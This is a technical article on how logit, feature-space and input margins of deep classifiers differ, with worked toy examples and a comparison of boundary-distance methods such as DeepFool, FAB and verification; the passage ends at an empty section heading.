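# Margins in the output and representation spaces of deep networks compared with input-space margins

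## Three margins and a small network where they disagree

A classifier's margin at a given input measures how far that input is from a change of decision. The notion comes from linear classifiers, above all the support vector machine, which chooses the separating plane with the widest gap to the nearest training examples. For a linear classifier, that gap is an ordinary distance with a simple formula. A deep network passes its input through many layers before it scores the classes, so the gap can be measured in the input, the internal representations, or the final scores. The results differ, but people call all of them margins. Mouton (2024) remarks on the resulting confusion in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, and Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) warn in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* that output margins and input margins are "very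 different" despite the similar name.

Most of the practical interest lies in the input. An image classifier can change its answer when someone alters the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Such an alteration is called an adversarial perturbation, and the size of the smallest one that works is a measure of how robust the decision is. Finding it takes a lot of computation for a deep network, whereas every prediction already produces the gap between output scores. That gap is sometimes a good substitute for the size of the smallest perturbation, but it can also mislead. After the definitions, a network small enough to solve by hand shows how.

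### The classifier, its boundary and the logit margin

Take a network that assigns an input $x$, a list of $n$ numbers such as pixel values, to one of $K$ classes. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, split such a network into two parts. The feature extractor $h$ consists of all layers up to the last hidden one and turns the input into a list of $m$ features, $z = h(x)$. The linear head holds a weight vector $w_k$ and a bias $b_k$ for each class $k$, and computes

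$$f_k(x) = w_k^\top h(x) + b_k .$$

The logit of class $k$, $f_k(x)$, is its raw score before the softmax function turns all the scores into probabilities. The network predicts the class with the highest logit. All the nonlinearity between the input and the logits is in $h$. In many networks it comes from the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

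Write $i$ for the predicted class and $j$ for any rival. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, define the boundary between two classes as the set of inputs where their logits are equal:

$$B_{ij} = \{x : f_i(x) = f_j(x)\} .$$

The classifier's decision boundary is the part of these sets where the tied logits are also the two highest, since a tie for third place doesn't change the decision. The boundary is defined the same way in feature space, where it is made of flat pieces because the head is linear and the points $z$ with $w_i^\top z + b_i = w_j^\top z + b_j$ form a hyperplane. In input space, the boundary consists of every $x$ that $h$ maps to the feature-space boundary, and it can bend.

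The logit margin, or output margin, is the highest logit minus the second highest:

$$m(x) = f_i(x) - \max_{j \neq i} f_j(x) .$$

This number is never negative when $i$ is the predicted class. Some papers, including the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), use the true class instead. The margin is then negative on misclassified inputs, and computing it requires the label. The two versions agree on correctly classified inputs.

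The logit margin guarantees that the label stays the same under any sufficiently small change in the logits. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026) studies how decisions change when engineers store a network's weights at lower numerical precision, which shifts the logits a little. If no logit moves by more than $\eta$ and the margin exceeds $2\eta$, the label cannot change, because the leading class can lose at most $\eta$ and a rival can gain at most $\eta$. The logit margin is therefore a distance in the space of scores, but it does not by itself show how large an input change would shift the scores by that distance.

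### The input margin, and why it needs a norm

The input margin is the size of the smallest input change that alters the predicted class:

$$d_{\text{in}}(x) = \inf\{\lVert\delta\rVert_p : \hat y(x+\delta) \neq \hat y(x)\},$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted class and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_p$ is a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a vector. The usual family is $\lVert\delta\rVert_p = (\sum_k |\delta_k|^p)^{1/p}$. With $p=2$ it is ordinary length. With $p=1$ it is the total of all the changes, and in the limit $p=\infty$ it is the largest single change. An $\ell_\infty$ margin of 8/255, on pixel values that run from 0 to 1, means that no decision changes as long as each value moves by less than 8 of its 255 brightness steps.

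An input margin is hard to interpret unless its norm is stated. For any vector of $n$ numbers, the $\ell_2$ norm lies between the $\ell_\infty$ norm and $\sqrt n$ times the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 3,072 values, and $\sqrt{3072}$ is about 55. An image with an $\ell_\infty$ margin of $r$ could therefore have an $\ell_2$ margin anywhere from $r$ to about $55r$. Changing the norm can also change which of two images has the larger margin.

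### The feature-space margin in closed form

The feature-space margin is defined like the input margin, but with the features $z = h(x)$ in place of the input. It is the size of the smallest displacement $\eta$ of $z$ that changes the linear head's prediction. Because the head is linear, we can compute this distance exactly.

Start with a single rival $j$. At the displaced point $z+\eta$ the gap between the two logits is

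$$f_i(x) - f_j(x) + (w_i - w_j)^\top \eta ,$$

so the displacement reaches the boundary when $(w_i-w_j)^\top\eta = -(f_i(x)-f_j(x))$. How short can such an $\eta$ be? Elsayed and colleagues answer this with the dual norm. The dual of $\ell_p$ is $\ell_q$ with $1/p + 1/q = 1$, so $\ell_2$ is its own dual, while $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ are duals of each other. Hölder's inequality states that $|a^\top\eta| \le \lVert a\rVert_q \lVert\eta\rVert_p$ for any two vectors. With $a = w_i - w_j$ it follows that

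$$\lVert\eta\rVert_p \;\ge\; \frac{f_i(x)-f_j(x)}{\lVert w_i-w_j\rVert_q} .$$

Some displacement always attains this bound, so the right-hand side is the exact distance to the hyperplane. For $\ell_2$, this displacement is a step straight towards the hyperplane, against the direction of $w_i-w_j$. For $\ell_\infty$, it changes every feature by the same amount, each with whichever sign narrows the gap, so the absolute values of all the entries of $w_i-w_j$ add up. For $\ell_1$, it changes only the feature where $w_i-w_j$ has its largest entry in absolute value.

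Now bring in the other rivals. The region where the head outputs class $i$ is a convex polyhedron with one potential face per rival, as Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, describe it for linear classifiers. The shortest way out of a polyhedron leads through its nearest face, which gives

$$d_{\text{feat}}(x) = \min_{j\neq i} \frac{f_i(x)-f_j(x)}{\lVert w_i-w_j\rVert_q} .$$

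The same method estimates margins at earlier layers and at the input, with gradients replacing the weight vectors, but these estimates are exact only in special cases.

The nearest face does not always belong to the class with the second-highest logit. Suppose the runner-up trails by 2 and its weight vector is at distance 1 from $w_i$, while a third class trails by 3 and its weight vector is at distance 2. The hyperplanes are then 2 and 1.5 away, so the third class determines the feature-space margin, while the logit margin depends only on the runner-up.

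Such discrepancies disappear when the class weights are equally spaced, meaning $\lVert w_i-w_j\rVert_q$ has the same value $C$ for every pair of classes. The constant then factors out of the minimum, so $d_{\text{feat}}(x) = m(x)/C$ and the two margins rank all inputs in the same order. If the spacings instead vary between $C_{\min}$ and $C_{\max}$, the feature-space margin lies between $m/C_{\max}$ and $m/C_{\min}$. The two margins can then rank two inputs differently only when the logit margins differ by a factor of at most $C_{\max}/C_{\min}$.

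*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) gives a reason to expect roughly equal spacing in practice. It reports that the class weights drift towards equal lengths and equal angles when training continues after the training error has reached zero. The limiting shape is a simplex equiangular tight frame, which *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning* (2022) defines as $K$ vectors of equal length with a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$ between every pair. If each vector has length $r$, the Euclidean distance between any two is $r\sqrt{2K/(K-1)}$, or about $1.49\,r$ for ten classes. This limit applies to training on balanced data, with equally many examples per class. It guarantees equal spacing only in the Euclidean norm, because vectors at equal $\ell_2$ distances can have unequal $\ell_1$ distances.

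Ngnawé and colleagues tested how much it matters to use the logit margin in place of the exact feature-space margin. They took 26 networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations, half on CIFAR-10 and half on the hundred-class CIFAR-100, and ranked test images by each margin. They then compared both rankings with the ranking by estimated input margin, using the Kendall rank correlation, which runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Switching between the logit and feature-space margins changed this correlation by at most 0.04 on any network, so the choice between them hardly matters for these models. Equal spacing does not determine whether either one tracks the input margin.

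### Two inputs in the wrong order

Let the input be a single number $x$. The feature extractor produces two features, $z = (\text{ReLU}(x), \text{ReLU}(-x))$, so the first is active for positive inputs and the second for negative ones. The head multiplies the first feature by 10 and leaves the second unchanged, giving logits of $10\,\text{ReLU}(x)$ for class A and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$ for class B.

The network predicts A for every positive $x$ and B for every negative $x$, so the only boundary point is $x=0$ and the input margin is $|x|$. The weight vectors are $(10, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and their difference, $(10, -1)$, has Euclidean length $\sqrt{101} \approx 10.05$. Here are the three margins at two inputs.

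| Input | Features | Logits (A, B) | Logit margin | Feature-space margin | Input margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 0.3$ | (0.3, 0) | 3, 0 | 3 | 0.299 | 0.3 |
| $x = -2$ | (0, 2) | 0, 2 | 2 | 0.199 | 2 |

The input −2 is almost seven times as far from the boundary as 0.3, yet its output and representation margins are both smaller. Someone who used either margin to find the inputs that most need checking would wrongly choose −2 over 0.3.

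Unequal spacing cannot explain the disagreement, because two classes have only one pair of weight vectors. The feature-space margin is therefore exactly the logit margin divided by 10.05. Changing the norm in feature space does not remove the disagreement either, since the two margins are 3/11 and 2/11 under $\ell_\infty$ and 3/10 and 2/10 under $\ell_1$. The feature extractor also does not stretch one side more than the other, because moving $x$ without changing its sign moves the features by exactly the same amount.

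In feature space, the boundary is the line $z_2 = 10 z_1$, which is less than six degrees from the vertical axis. The input −2 has features (0, 2), and the closest point on the line is about (0.198, 1.980). The problem is that no input can produce this point, because both features are positive there and $x$ would have to be positive and negative at once. Inputs can only produce features on the two positive half-axes, which meet the boundary line only at the origin. To reach the boundary, the features of −2 therefore have to move down the vertical axis to the origin, a distance of 2.

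For $x = 0.3$ the closest boundary point, roughly (0.003, 0.030), is also unreachable. But the boundary line is nearly perpendicular to the horizontal axis, so this point is close to the corner and the shortcut reduces the distance by only half a percent, compared with 90 percent for $x = -2$.

On either side of zero, all three margins rank inputs in the same order, because the logit margin is $10x$ for positive inputs and $|x|$ for negative ones. The order reverses only between a positive input $a$ and a negative input $-b$ with $b$ between $a$ and $10a$. A test confined to one predicted class would therefore miss the disagreement.

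### How common unreachable points are

The two-feature network is typical in that no input reaches some of the boundary points in its feature space. If a network's last hidden layer ends in a ReLU, no feature is ever negative, so no input reaches a boundary point with a negative coordinate. A ReLU network with more features than input dimensions also cannot fill its feature space, just as a bent line cannot fill a plane.

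Other architectures leave fewer outputs unreachable. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that some two-layer blocks with ReLU, or its smooth relative GeLU, cannot produce every possible output. It also proves that blocks can do so if they first normalise their input and then add the result of the computation to the original input. This design is standard in transformers, so the argument from unreachable points is weaker for such blocks. It still has some force, because the theorem guarantees only that some real vector maps to the boundary point, and that vector may be far from $x$ or have pixel values that no image can have.

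Language models are at the other extreme because their inputs are discrete. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) points out that there are only countably many prompts, so prompts can produce only a countable set of isolated activations in a continuous space. Almost no point in that space, and so almost no point on a boundary in it, corresponds to a prompt.

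*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that deciding whether a given ReLU network reaches every output point, leaving no gaps, is NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. Even a complete map of the reachable points would not give the distance in input space to the nearest boundary point.

### What rescaling the weights does to each margin

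Units are a second source of disagreement. Many different sets of weights can give the same decisions, but the output and representation margins depend on which set training produced.

Multiplying every weight and bias of the head by 10 makes all logits ten times larger, so the logit margins in the example become 30 and 20. The feature-space margins stay at 0.299 and 0.199 because the logit gap in the numerator and the weight difference in the denominator both grow tenfold. The input margins remain 0.3 and 2 because the network still classifies every input the same way.

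Rescaling inside the network can change the feature-space margins without changing the logits. Because $\text{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\text{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $c$, multiplying the weights and biases of the last hidden layer by 10 and dividing the head's weights by 10 leaves every logit unchanged. The features become ten times larger, and the feature-space margins rise to 2.99 and 1.99. In *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) point out that this kind of rescaling can inflate distances at any hidden layer without changing the network's classifications. They divide the distances by the spread of the layer's activations to cancel the effect.

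Each hidden unit can also have its own positive factor $\alpha$, as *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) describes. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by $\alpha$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $\alpha$ leaves the network's function unchanged. In the example, a factor of 10 on the first unit and 1 on the second turns the head's weight vectors into $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The feature-space margins become $3/\sqrt2 \approx 2.12$ and $2/\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$, still in the wrong order. No choice of factors can correct the order, because with two classes the feature-space margin is the logit margin divided by a constant that is the same for every input, and rescaling leaves the logit margins at 3 and 2. With three or more classes, rescaling individual units can change the feature-space ranking even though the function stays the same.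 Different pairs of classes rely on different units, so the distances between their weight vectors change by different factors, and two inputs with different nearest rival classes can swap places.

The feature-space and logit margins can also change together without affecting any decision. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the weights of any one hidden layer by 10 multiplies the features and the logits by 10, so both margins also grow by a factor of 10.

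These rescalings do not change the input margin, because its definition depends only on the predicted class. Any other change that preserves every decision also preserves the input margin, even if it is not a rescaling. *Dynamics to decision* (2026) compares training objectives for a two-class problem with Gaussian data. Training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, ideally gives a logit that rises at a constant rate across the input space, while another objective gives one that is steepest at the boundary. Both recover the same boundary, so every input has the same input margin under either objective, but the logit margins differ by amounts that vary across the input space. Changing the units of the input does change the input margin. For example, pixel values from 0 to 255 give margins 255 times as large as values from 0 to 1.

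A logit margin of 3 doesn't indicate the same robustness in every network. For each network, Ngnawé and colleagues set a logit-margin threshold so that 95 percent of the images that an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of 8/255 can flip would fall below it. On CIFAR-10, these thresholds ranged from 1.20 to 11.04 across networks. Multiplying all of a network's logits by the same positive factor preserves the order of its inputs by logit margin, which is why their criterion for trusting the logit margin, margin consistency, depends only on order.

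### Costs

Once the network has made its prediction, the logit margin takes one subtraction to compute, and the feature-space margin takes one division per rival class. Ngnawé and colleagues put the time for the search over rivals at up to a second, compared with microseconds for the logit margin. But the distances between weight vectors depend only on the head, so computing them once and storing them, 45 for ten classes or 4,950 for a hundred, avoids most of the computation.

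The input margin is harder to compute. According to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), verifying robustness is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an approximation of the $\ell_1$ input margin within a factor of about the logarithm of the number of neurons. The computation can still be easy for particular inputs. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) shows that the linear formula is exact when the boundary lies within the region around the input where the network is linear.

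Otherwise, people search for a small perturbation that changes the predicted class, and its size is an upper bound on the margin. DeepFool, the search algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, took between 50 milliseconds and 1.1 seconds per image on a 2015 laptop or a modest graphics card, but it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. Greater precision takes far more computation. Mouton treated each margin as a constrained optimisation problem and solved 8.91 million of them for small networks on 240 processor cores. Paiton and colleagues, who wanted the boundary distance in many directions around each image, used only 100 images.

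| Margin | Cost for one input | Question it answers | What changes it while every decision stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | One subtraction after the prediction | How far can the scores shift before the top two classes tie? | Scaling the logits, or reshaping them away from the boundary |
| Feature-space margin | One division per rival class, with the weight distances stored | How far must the last hidden representation move, towards reachable points or not, before the head changes its answer? | Scaling hidden units, even when all logits stay the same |
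| Input margin | No efficient exact method for ReLU networks in general; a search gives an upper bound in a fraction of a second to seconds | What is the smallest change to the input, in a stated norm, that alters the predicted class? | No change to the weights; only a change of norm or of input units |

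## Measuring distance to the boundary at hidden layers and at the input

The fastest way to estimate how far an input is from the decision boundary is to treat the network as linear. Slower methods search for an actual point on the boundary, and the slowest can prove that no closer point exists. Most of these methods work at hidden layers as well as at the input, though the two require very different amounts of computation.

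### The first-order estimate

Let $x^l$ be the activations of layer $l$, with $x^0$ for the input itself. The first-order estimate, which Mouton gives in the same form for every layer, takes the formula for the feature-space margin and puts gradients in place of the weight vectors:

$$\hat d_l(x) = \min_{j\neq i} \frac{f_i(x)-f_j(x)}{\lVert \nabla_{x^l} f_i(x) - \nabla_{x^l} f_j(x)\rVert_q} .$$

The gradient $\nabla_{x^l} f_i$ lists how fast the logit of class $i$ changes with each activation in layer $l$. The fraction is the distance at which the gap between two logits would reach zero if both kept changing at their current rates. The logits are linear in the last hidden layer's activations, so the estimate at that layer equals the exact feature-space margin. At earlier layers and at the input, it is guaranteed to be exact only if the network is linear throughout the region between the point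 and the boundary.

The two-feature network of the previous section meets this condition. At $x = 0.3$ the logit gap is 3 and changes by 10 per unit of $x$, so the estimated distance to the boundary is 0.3. At $x = -2$ the gap is 2 and changes by 1 per unit, so the estimate is 2. Both estimates are exact, and they rank the two inputs correctly, unlike the logit and feature-space margins.

The estimate can go wrong, for example, with a classifier of a single number $x$ that has a logit of $x^2$ for class A and a constant logit of 1 for class B. It predicts B between −1 and 1 and A everywhere else, so the boundary is the two points −1 and 1.

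| Input | Logit gap | Size of its gradient | First-order estimate | Input margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.21 | 2.2 | 0.095 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.2 | 4.95 | 0.9 |

At $x = 3$ the estimate is too small because the gap closes quickly at first and then more slowly. At $x = 0.5$ it is too large because the gap closes faster as $x$ approaches 1. At $x = 0.1$ the function is almost flat, and the estimate is more than five times the true distance. At $x = 0$ the gradient vanishes, so the estimate is undefined. A first-order estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound, and its value alone is not enough to tell whether it is too large or too small.

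Estimating the distance this way takes one forward pass through the network and one backward pass per class to compute gradients. Comparing the predicted class only with the runner-up avoids most of the backward passes, but it can miss a third class whose boundary is closer.

### DeepFool

DeepFool, a search algorithm by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, applies the first-order estimate repeatedly, moving the input after each estimate. For the Euclidean norm, it works as follows.

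1. At the current point, compute the logit gap and the gradient difference for every rival class.
2. Divide each gap by the length of its gradient difference, and choose the class with the smallest result.
3. Move straight to the hyperplane where that class would tie with the original one if the network were linear.
4. Repeat from the new point until the predicted class changes.
5. Add up all the moves and lengthen the total by 2 percent.

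For other norms, the dual norm replaces the Euclidean one in the second step, and the direction of the move changes. For example, an $\ell_\infty$ move shifts every pixel with a nonzero gradient difference by the same amount.

In the example, DeepFool moves from 3 to 1.67, then to 1.13, then to 1.008. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that with two classes these are the steps of Newton's method for finding a root. Here the steps approach the boundary without crossing it, so the algorithm adds the last 2 percent, which moves the point to about 0.96, where the class is B. The reported distance is 2.04, much closer to the true margin of 2 than the first-order estimate of 1.33.

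The result is worse when DeepFool starts from 0.5. The first step is 0.75 long and lands at 1.25, well past the boundary. Because the class has changed, DeepFool stops and returns a distance of 0.765, although the true margin is 0.5.

Both results are upper bounds on the smallest change that alters the class, because the search ends at an actual input with a different class. But DeepFool is greedy and takes whichever move looks shortest from the current point, even if a different route would end closer to the original input.

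DeepFool was still a large improvement on the methods of its time. On one CIFAR-10 network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that its perturbations averaged 0.023 times the length of the image, compared with 0.12 for the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step along the sign of the loss gradient. An older optimisation method reached 0.024 but took more than 50 seconds per image, compared with 1.1 seconds for DeepFool.

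### Mouton's changes to DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed DeepFool to measure robustness both quickly and accurately. Mouton changed it in several ways to make the measurement more precise.

The first change is to take only a fraction of each move, such as a quarter. In a space with many dimensions, the apparent direction of the nearest boundary can change as the search gets slightly closer to it. Shorter moves let the search correct its direction more often.

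The second is to let the search step back. The original algorithm stops as soon as the class changes, but Mouton keeps the sign of the logit gap, so a point that has crossed the boundary moves back towards it. In the example, a search that starts at 0.5 and lands at 1.25 returns to 1.025 and then to 1.0003, which gives a distance very close to the correct 0.5.

Mouton also clips every new point to the valid data range, so that pixels stay between black and white. The search ends when the distance converges, when the logit gap at the current point stops shrinking, or after a maximum number of steps.

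To test these settings, Mouton measured the boundary distance for 500 training images on each of ten CIFAR-10 networks, with moves of 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the full length. Shorter moves led to closer boundary points but took more steps. Stopping once the distance changed by less than 0.01, instead of 0.001, saved many steps at the 25 percent setting and hardly changed the distances.

### FAB, a search that stays near the original input

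DeepFool projects the current point onto the estimated boundary at every step without drawing it back towards the original input. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, designed a search called FAB to address this weakness.

Like DeepFool, FAB replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point and finds the nearest estimated boundary. It then computes two projections onto that hyperplane, one from the current point and one from the original input. The next point is a weighted average of the two. The weight on the original input's projection is

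$$\alpha = \min\left\{\frac{d_{\text{current}}}{d_{\text{current}} + d_{\text{original}}},\ \alpha_{\max}\right\},$$

where the two distances run from the current point and the original input to the hyperplane, and $\alpha_{\max}$ is 0.1 in the CIFAR-10 experiments. When the current point is almost on the boundary, $\alpha$ is close to zero and the search stays where it is, because the linear approximation is only reliable nearby.

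FAB also takes the limits on pixel values into account when it projects, finding the nearest point on the hyperplane that is within those limits, if there is one. DeepFool, as Croce and Hein ran it, ignores the limits while projecting and clips the result afterwards, which can move the point off the hyperplane.

FAB makes each move slightly longer than necessary (5 percent on CIFAR-10) to help the search cross the boundary. Whenever the class changes, it records the point if it is the closest so far, then moves a tenth of the way back to the original input and continues, so that it can follow the boundary towards closer points. At the end, three quick steps along the line between the best point and the original input remove most of the remaining overshoot. The search can restart from random points at half the best distance found so far.

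Croce and Hein compared the methods on six networks, trained on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, at five perturbation sizes each. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, average robust accuracy was 56.1 percent when measured with DeepFool and 35.6 percent with FAB using 100 restarts. A search can only overstate robust accuracy, by missing perturbations, so DeepFool's figure was at least 20 points too high on average. In the worst case, DeepFool's figure was 91 points higher than the best attack's.

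FAB is not always the best search either. Under $\ell_\infty$, one of its results on these networks was 17 points above the best one, and on a subset of ImageNet a different attack did slightly better under both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$. On CIFAR-10, FAB took about 1.2 seconds per image with ten restarts and 12 seconds with a hundred. Computing a gradient for every class takes a lot of computation when there are many classes, so Croce and Hein also provide a version that targets one other class at a time, starting with the runner-up.

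### Constrained optimisation and exact verification

A general-purpose optimiser can estimate the margin by minimising the distance from $x$ to a new point $\hat x$, subject to $f_i(\hat x) = f_j(\hat x)$ and to the limits on pixel values. Mouton solved this problem for each rival class $j$, accepted a point if the two logits were within 0.001 of each other, and kept the smallest distance.

If a third class scores higher than both $i$ and $j$ at the point found, the distance is still an upper bound on the margin, because class $i$ no longer has the highest score there. It may not be the smallest distance, because the problem is not convex and an optimiser can stop at a boundary point that is closer than its neighbours but farther away than some point elsewhere. On the ten CIFAR-10 networks, the modified DeepFool found smaller distances than constrained optimisation whenever it took less than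 full steps, although Mouton had chosen constrained optimisation as the most precise method available.

To establish the exact margin, one must prove that no boundary point is closer than the one found. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, depending on the sign of its input. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is linear and the nearest boundary point is easy to find. But a network with 100 units has up to $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, combinations of states. Verifiers can rule out many combinations at once, but according to *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), the worst-case computation for complete methods, which always reach a definite answer, still grows exponentially with the size of the network.

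A complete verifier typically checks whether all inputs within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ keep the same class. To find the margin, one repeatedly halves the interval between a radius that passes and a radius that fails. Ten checks narrow the interval by a factor of about a thousand, but each check is a hard problem, and there are many images to test. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tries to reduce the computation by analysing the neighbourhoods of several images together.

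*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes the alternative, which is to approximate the bounds. Incomplete verifiers do this and return a radius within which the class provably stays the same. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) calls this radius a certified lower bound. The true margin may be much larger. If a search finds a different class at distance 0.5 and a verifier certifies a radius of 0.2, the margin is between 0.2 and 0.5.

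| Procedure | Result | Relation to the true margin | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order estimate | A number without a boundary point | Neither an upper nor a lower bound | One backward pass per class |
| DeepFool | A point with a different class | Upper bound, sometimes loose | The same, repeated for each move |
| Modified DeepFool | A point where two classes almost tie | Upper bound, apart from the small remaining gap | More and shorter moves |
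| FAB | A point with a different class | Upper bound, usually tighter than DeepFool's | About 1 to 12 seconds per CIFAR-10 image in Croce and Hein's tests |
| Constrained optimisation | A point where two classes almost tie | Upper bound, apart from the small remaining gap | A separate optimisation for every rival class |
| Incomplete verification | A certified radius | Lower bound | Lower than for complete verification |
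| Complete verification | A proof or a counterexample at each radius | Exact to any chosen precision, if it finishes | Exponential in the worst case |

Searching a hidden layer for activations across the decision boundary gives an upper bound on the margin at that layer, but not on the input margin, because there may be no input that produces those activations.

### How far off the first-order estimate is

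Mouton compared the first-order estimate with the modified DeepFool on two groups of ten networks from the PGDL challenge, a competition in predicting how well image classifiers perform on new data. The comparison used 500 training images per network. DeepFool took 100 quarter-length steps, and the top two logits differed by at most 0.0001 at every point it returned.

At the input, the average first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary was too large for all ten networks in the group trained on CIFAR-10 and nearly right for the other group. At the first convolutional layer, it was sometimes much too large and sometimes much too small for the CIFAR-10 networks, and slightly too small for the other group.

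Mouton also plotted the two measurements image by image for one network from each group. At both the input and the hidden layer, they agreed closely when the margin was small and differed more as it grew. Mouton's explanation is that a distant boundary point is more likely to be outside the region around the image where the network is linear. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary had earlier studied fully connected networks and also found good agreement for small margins, but severe underestimates for all larger ones. Mouton's overestimates show that larger margins are not always underestimated, so no single correction factor will fix the estimate.

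DeepFool's distance is an upper bound on the true distance, so a first-order estimate above it must be too large. An estimate below it might be closer to the true distance than DeepFool's if the search missed the nearest boundary point. The quarter-length moves make this less likely but don't rule it out.

The first-order estimate is most accurate where margins are small, which helps in finding fragile decisions. It is much less suitable for measuring how robust the other decisions are, or for comparing average margins between networks, since its error varies from one network to another.

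Better measurements are especially slow to compute at hidden layers. The largest convolutional layers in the collection have about 512,000 activations, compared with about 3,000 input values, and each step of the search needs gradients for all of them. Measuring the margins of 5,000 images on every network, at the input and the first convolutional layer, took Mouton about 14 days on a single Nvidia A30 graphics processor, including roughly ten days for the hidden layer.

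### Making hidden-layer margins comparable

A hidden-layer margin of 2 is hard to interpret without knowing how large the activations are. If activations range from 0 to 1 in one network and from 0 to 100 in another, the second will tend to have larger margins regardless of how it classifies inputs. As the previous section showed, rescaling a layer and undoing the change in the next layer can also make the margin arbitrarily large or small.

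Total-variance normalisation, which Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues introduced in 2018, divides each margin by the spread of the layer's activations. For a layer with $n_l$ activations, the spread is

$$TV^l = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{n_l} \text{Var}(x^l_k)} ,$$

where the variance of each activation runs over a sample of images. This is roughly the typical distance between an image's activations and the average activations of the layer.

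Suppose a layer has two units and three images produce the activations (0, 4), (3, 0) and (6, 8). The first unit takes the values 0, 3 and 6, with a sample variance of 9, and the second takes 4, 0 and 8, with a variance of 16. The spread is $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$, so a margin of 2 gives a normalised margin of 2/5 = 0.4. Multiplying the layer's activations by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 raises the margin to 20 and the spread to 50, so the normalised margin is still 0.4. A second network with a margin of 3 and a spread of 12 has a larger raw margin than the first but a smaller normalised margin of 0.25.

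Normalising divides every margin within one layer of one network by the same number, so it doesn't change which images have the largest margins. It does affect comparisons between layers or networks.

Mouton describes the method as a partial solution. It cancels a scaling factor shared by all units in a layer, but not factors that differ between units. In the example, multiplying only the first unit by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the decisions the same, but the variances become 900 and 16, and the spread becomes about 30.3. If the nearest boundary is in the direction of the second unit, the raw margin is still 2, but the normalised margin falls from 0.4 to 0.066. A difference between two networks' normalised margins can therefore still come from how their individual units are scaled.

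### The boundary around 100 images

Most searches return a single boundary point per image. To see what the boundary looks like in other directions, Paiton and colleagues took 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that all their networks classified correctly. For each image, they searched for the closest boundary point with an optimiser that kept pixel values within their limits, then repeatedly searched for the closest point in a direction orthogonal to all the previous ones, for 50 directions. All these distances are upper bounds in the $\ell_2$ norm.

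The networks came in pairs with the same architecture, one trained normally and one adversarially. The results show that adversarial training increases the distance to the boundary, although one sentence in the paper's abstract could be read as saying the opposite. The paper gives the accuracy of one pair at several perturbation lengths. Dividing each accuracy by the same network's accuracy on unchanged images gives the share of the 100 images whose closest boundary point found was farther away than that length.

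| Perturbation length ($\ell_2$) | Usual training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 95% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 72% |
| 1 | 0% | 40% |
| 2 | 0% | 3% |

The median distance is therefore between 0.1 and 0.25 after standard training and between 0.5 and 1 after adversarial training. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unchanged images from 95.3 to 90.8 percent.

The boundary is also close in many directions besides the nearest one. For the network with usual training, a change of length 0.25 along the tenth direction was enough to alter the decision for 89 of the 100 images. Paiton and colleagues then sampled random directions between the ones they had found, and the distance grew slowly and smoothly as they included more of them. This counts against the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points or the tips of narrow spikes in the boundary. However,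 many of the random directions left the range of valid pixel values before reaching the boundary, and Paiton and colleagues reported distances only for the rest.

For 50 of the images, they also measured the boundary's principal curvatures, which describe how strongly it bends in each direction. A flat surface has curvature zero, and a sphere of radius $r$ has curvature $1/r$ in every direction. After adversarial training, the boundary was flatter both near the images' adversarial examples and between pairs of test images. Distance and curvature depended much more on the type of training than on the architecture or test accuracy.

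The accuracy of a first-order estimate depends on how the logit gap changes between the input and the boundary, as well as on how flat the boundary is. In the example with logits $x^2$ and 1, the boundary is two points and cannot bend, yet the estimate is wrong by a factor of more than five at $x = 0.1$. So the curvature results do not establish that the first-order estimate is accurate for adversarially trained networks.

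Paiton and colleagues tested their curvature formula on spheres, whose curvature is known, before relying on it. For a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 10, which has curvature 0.1, the formula's average error was less than $10^{-16}$. A formula from earlier work was off by about 150,000, though they say it may have been correct in the setting where its author used it. A distance search can be tested in the same way. Running it on a linear classifier, where the exact margin is known, will expose many programming errors.

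### Checking a measured margin

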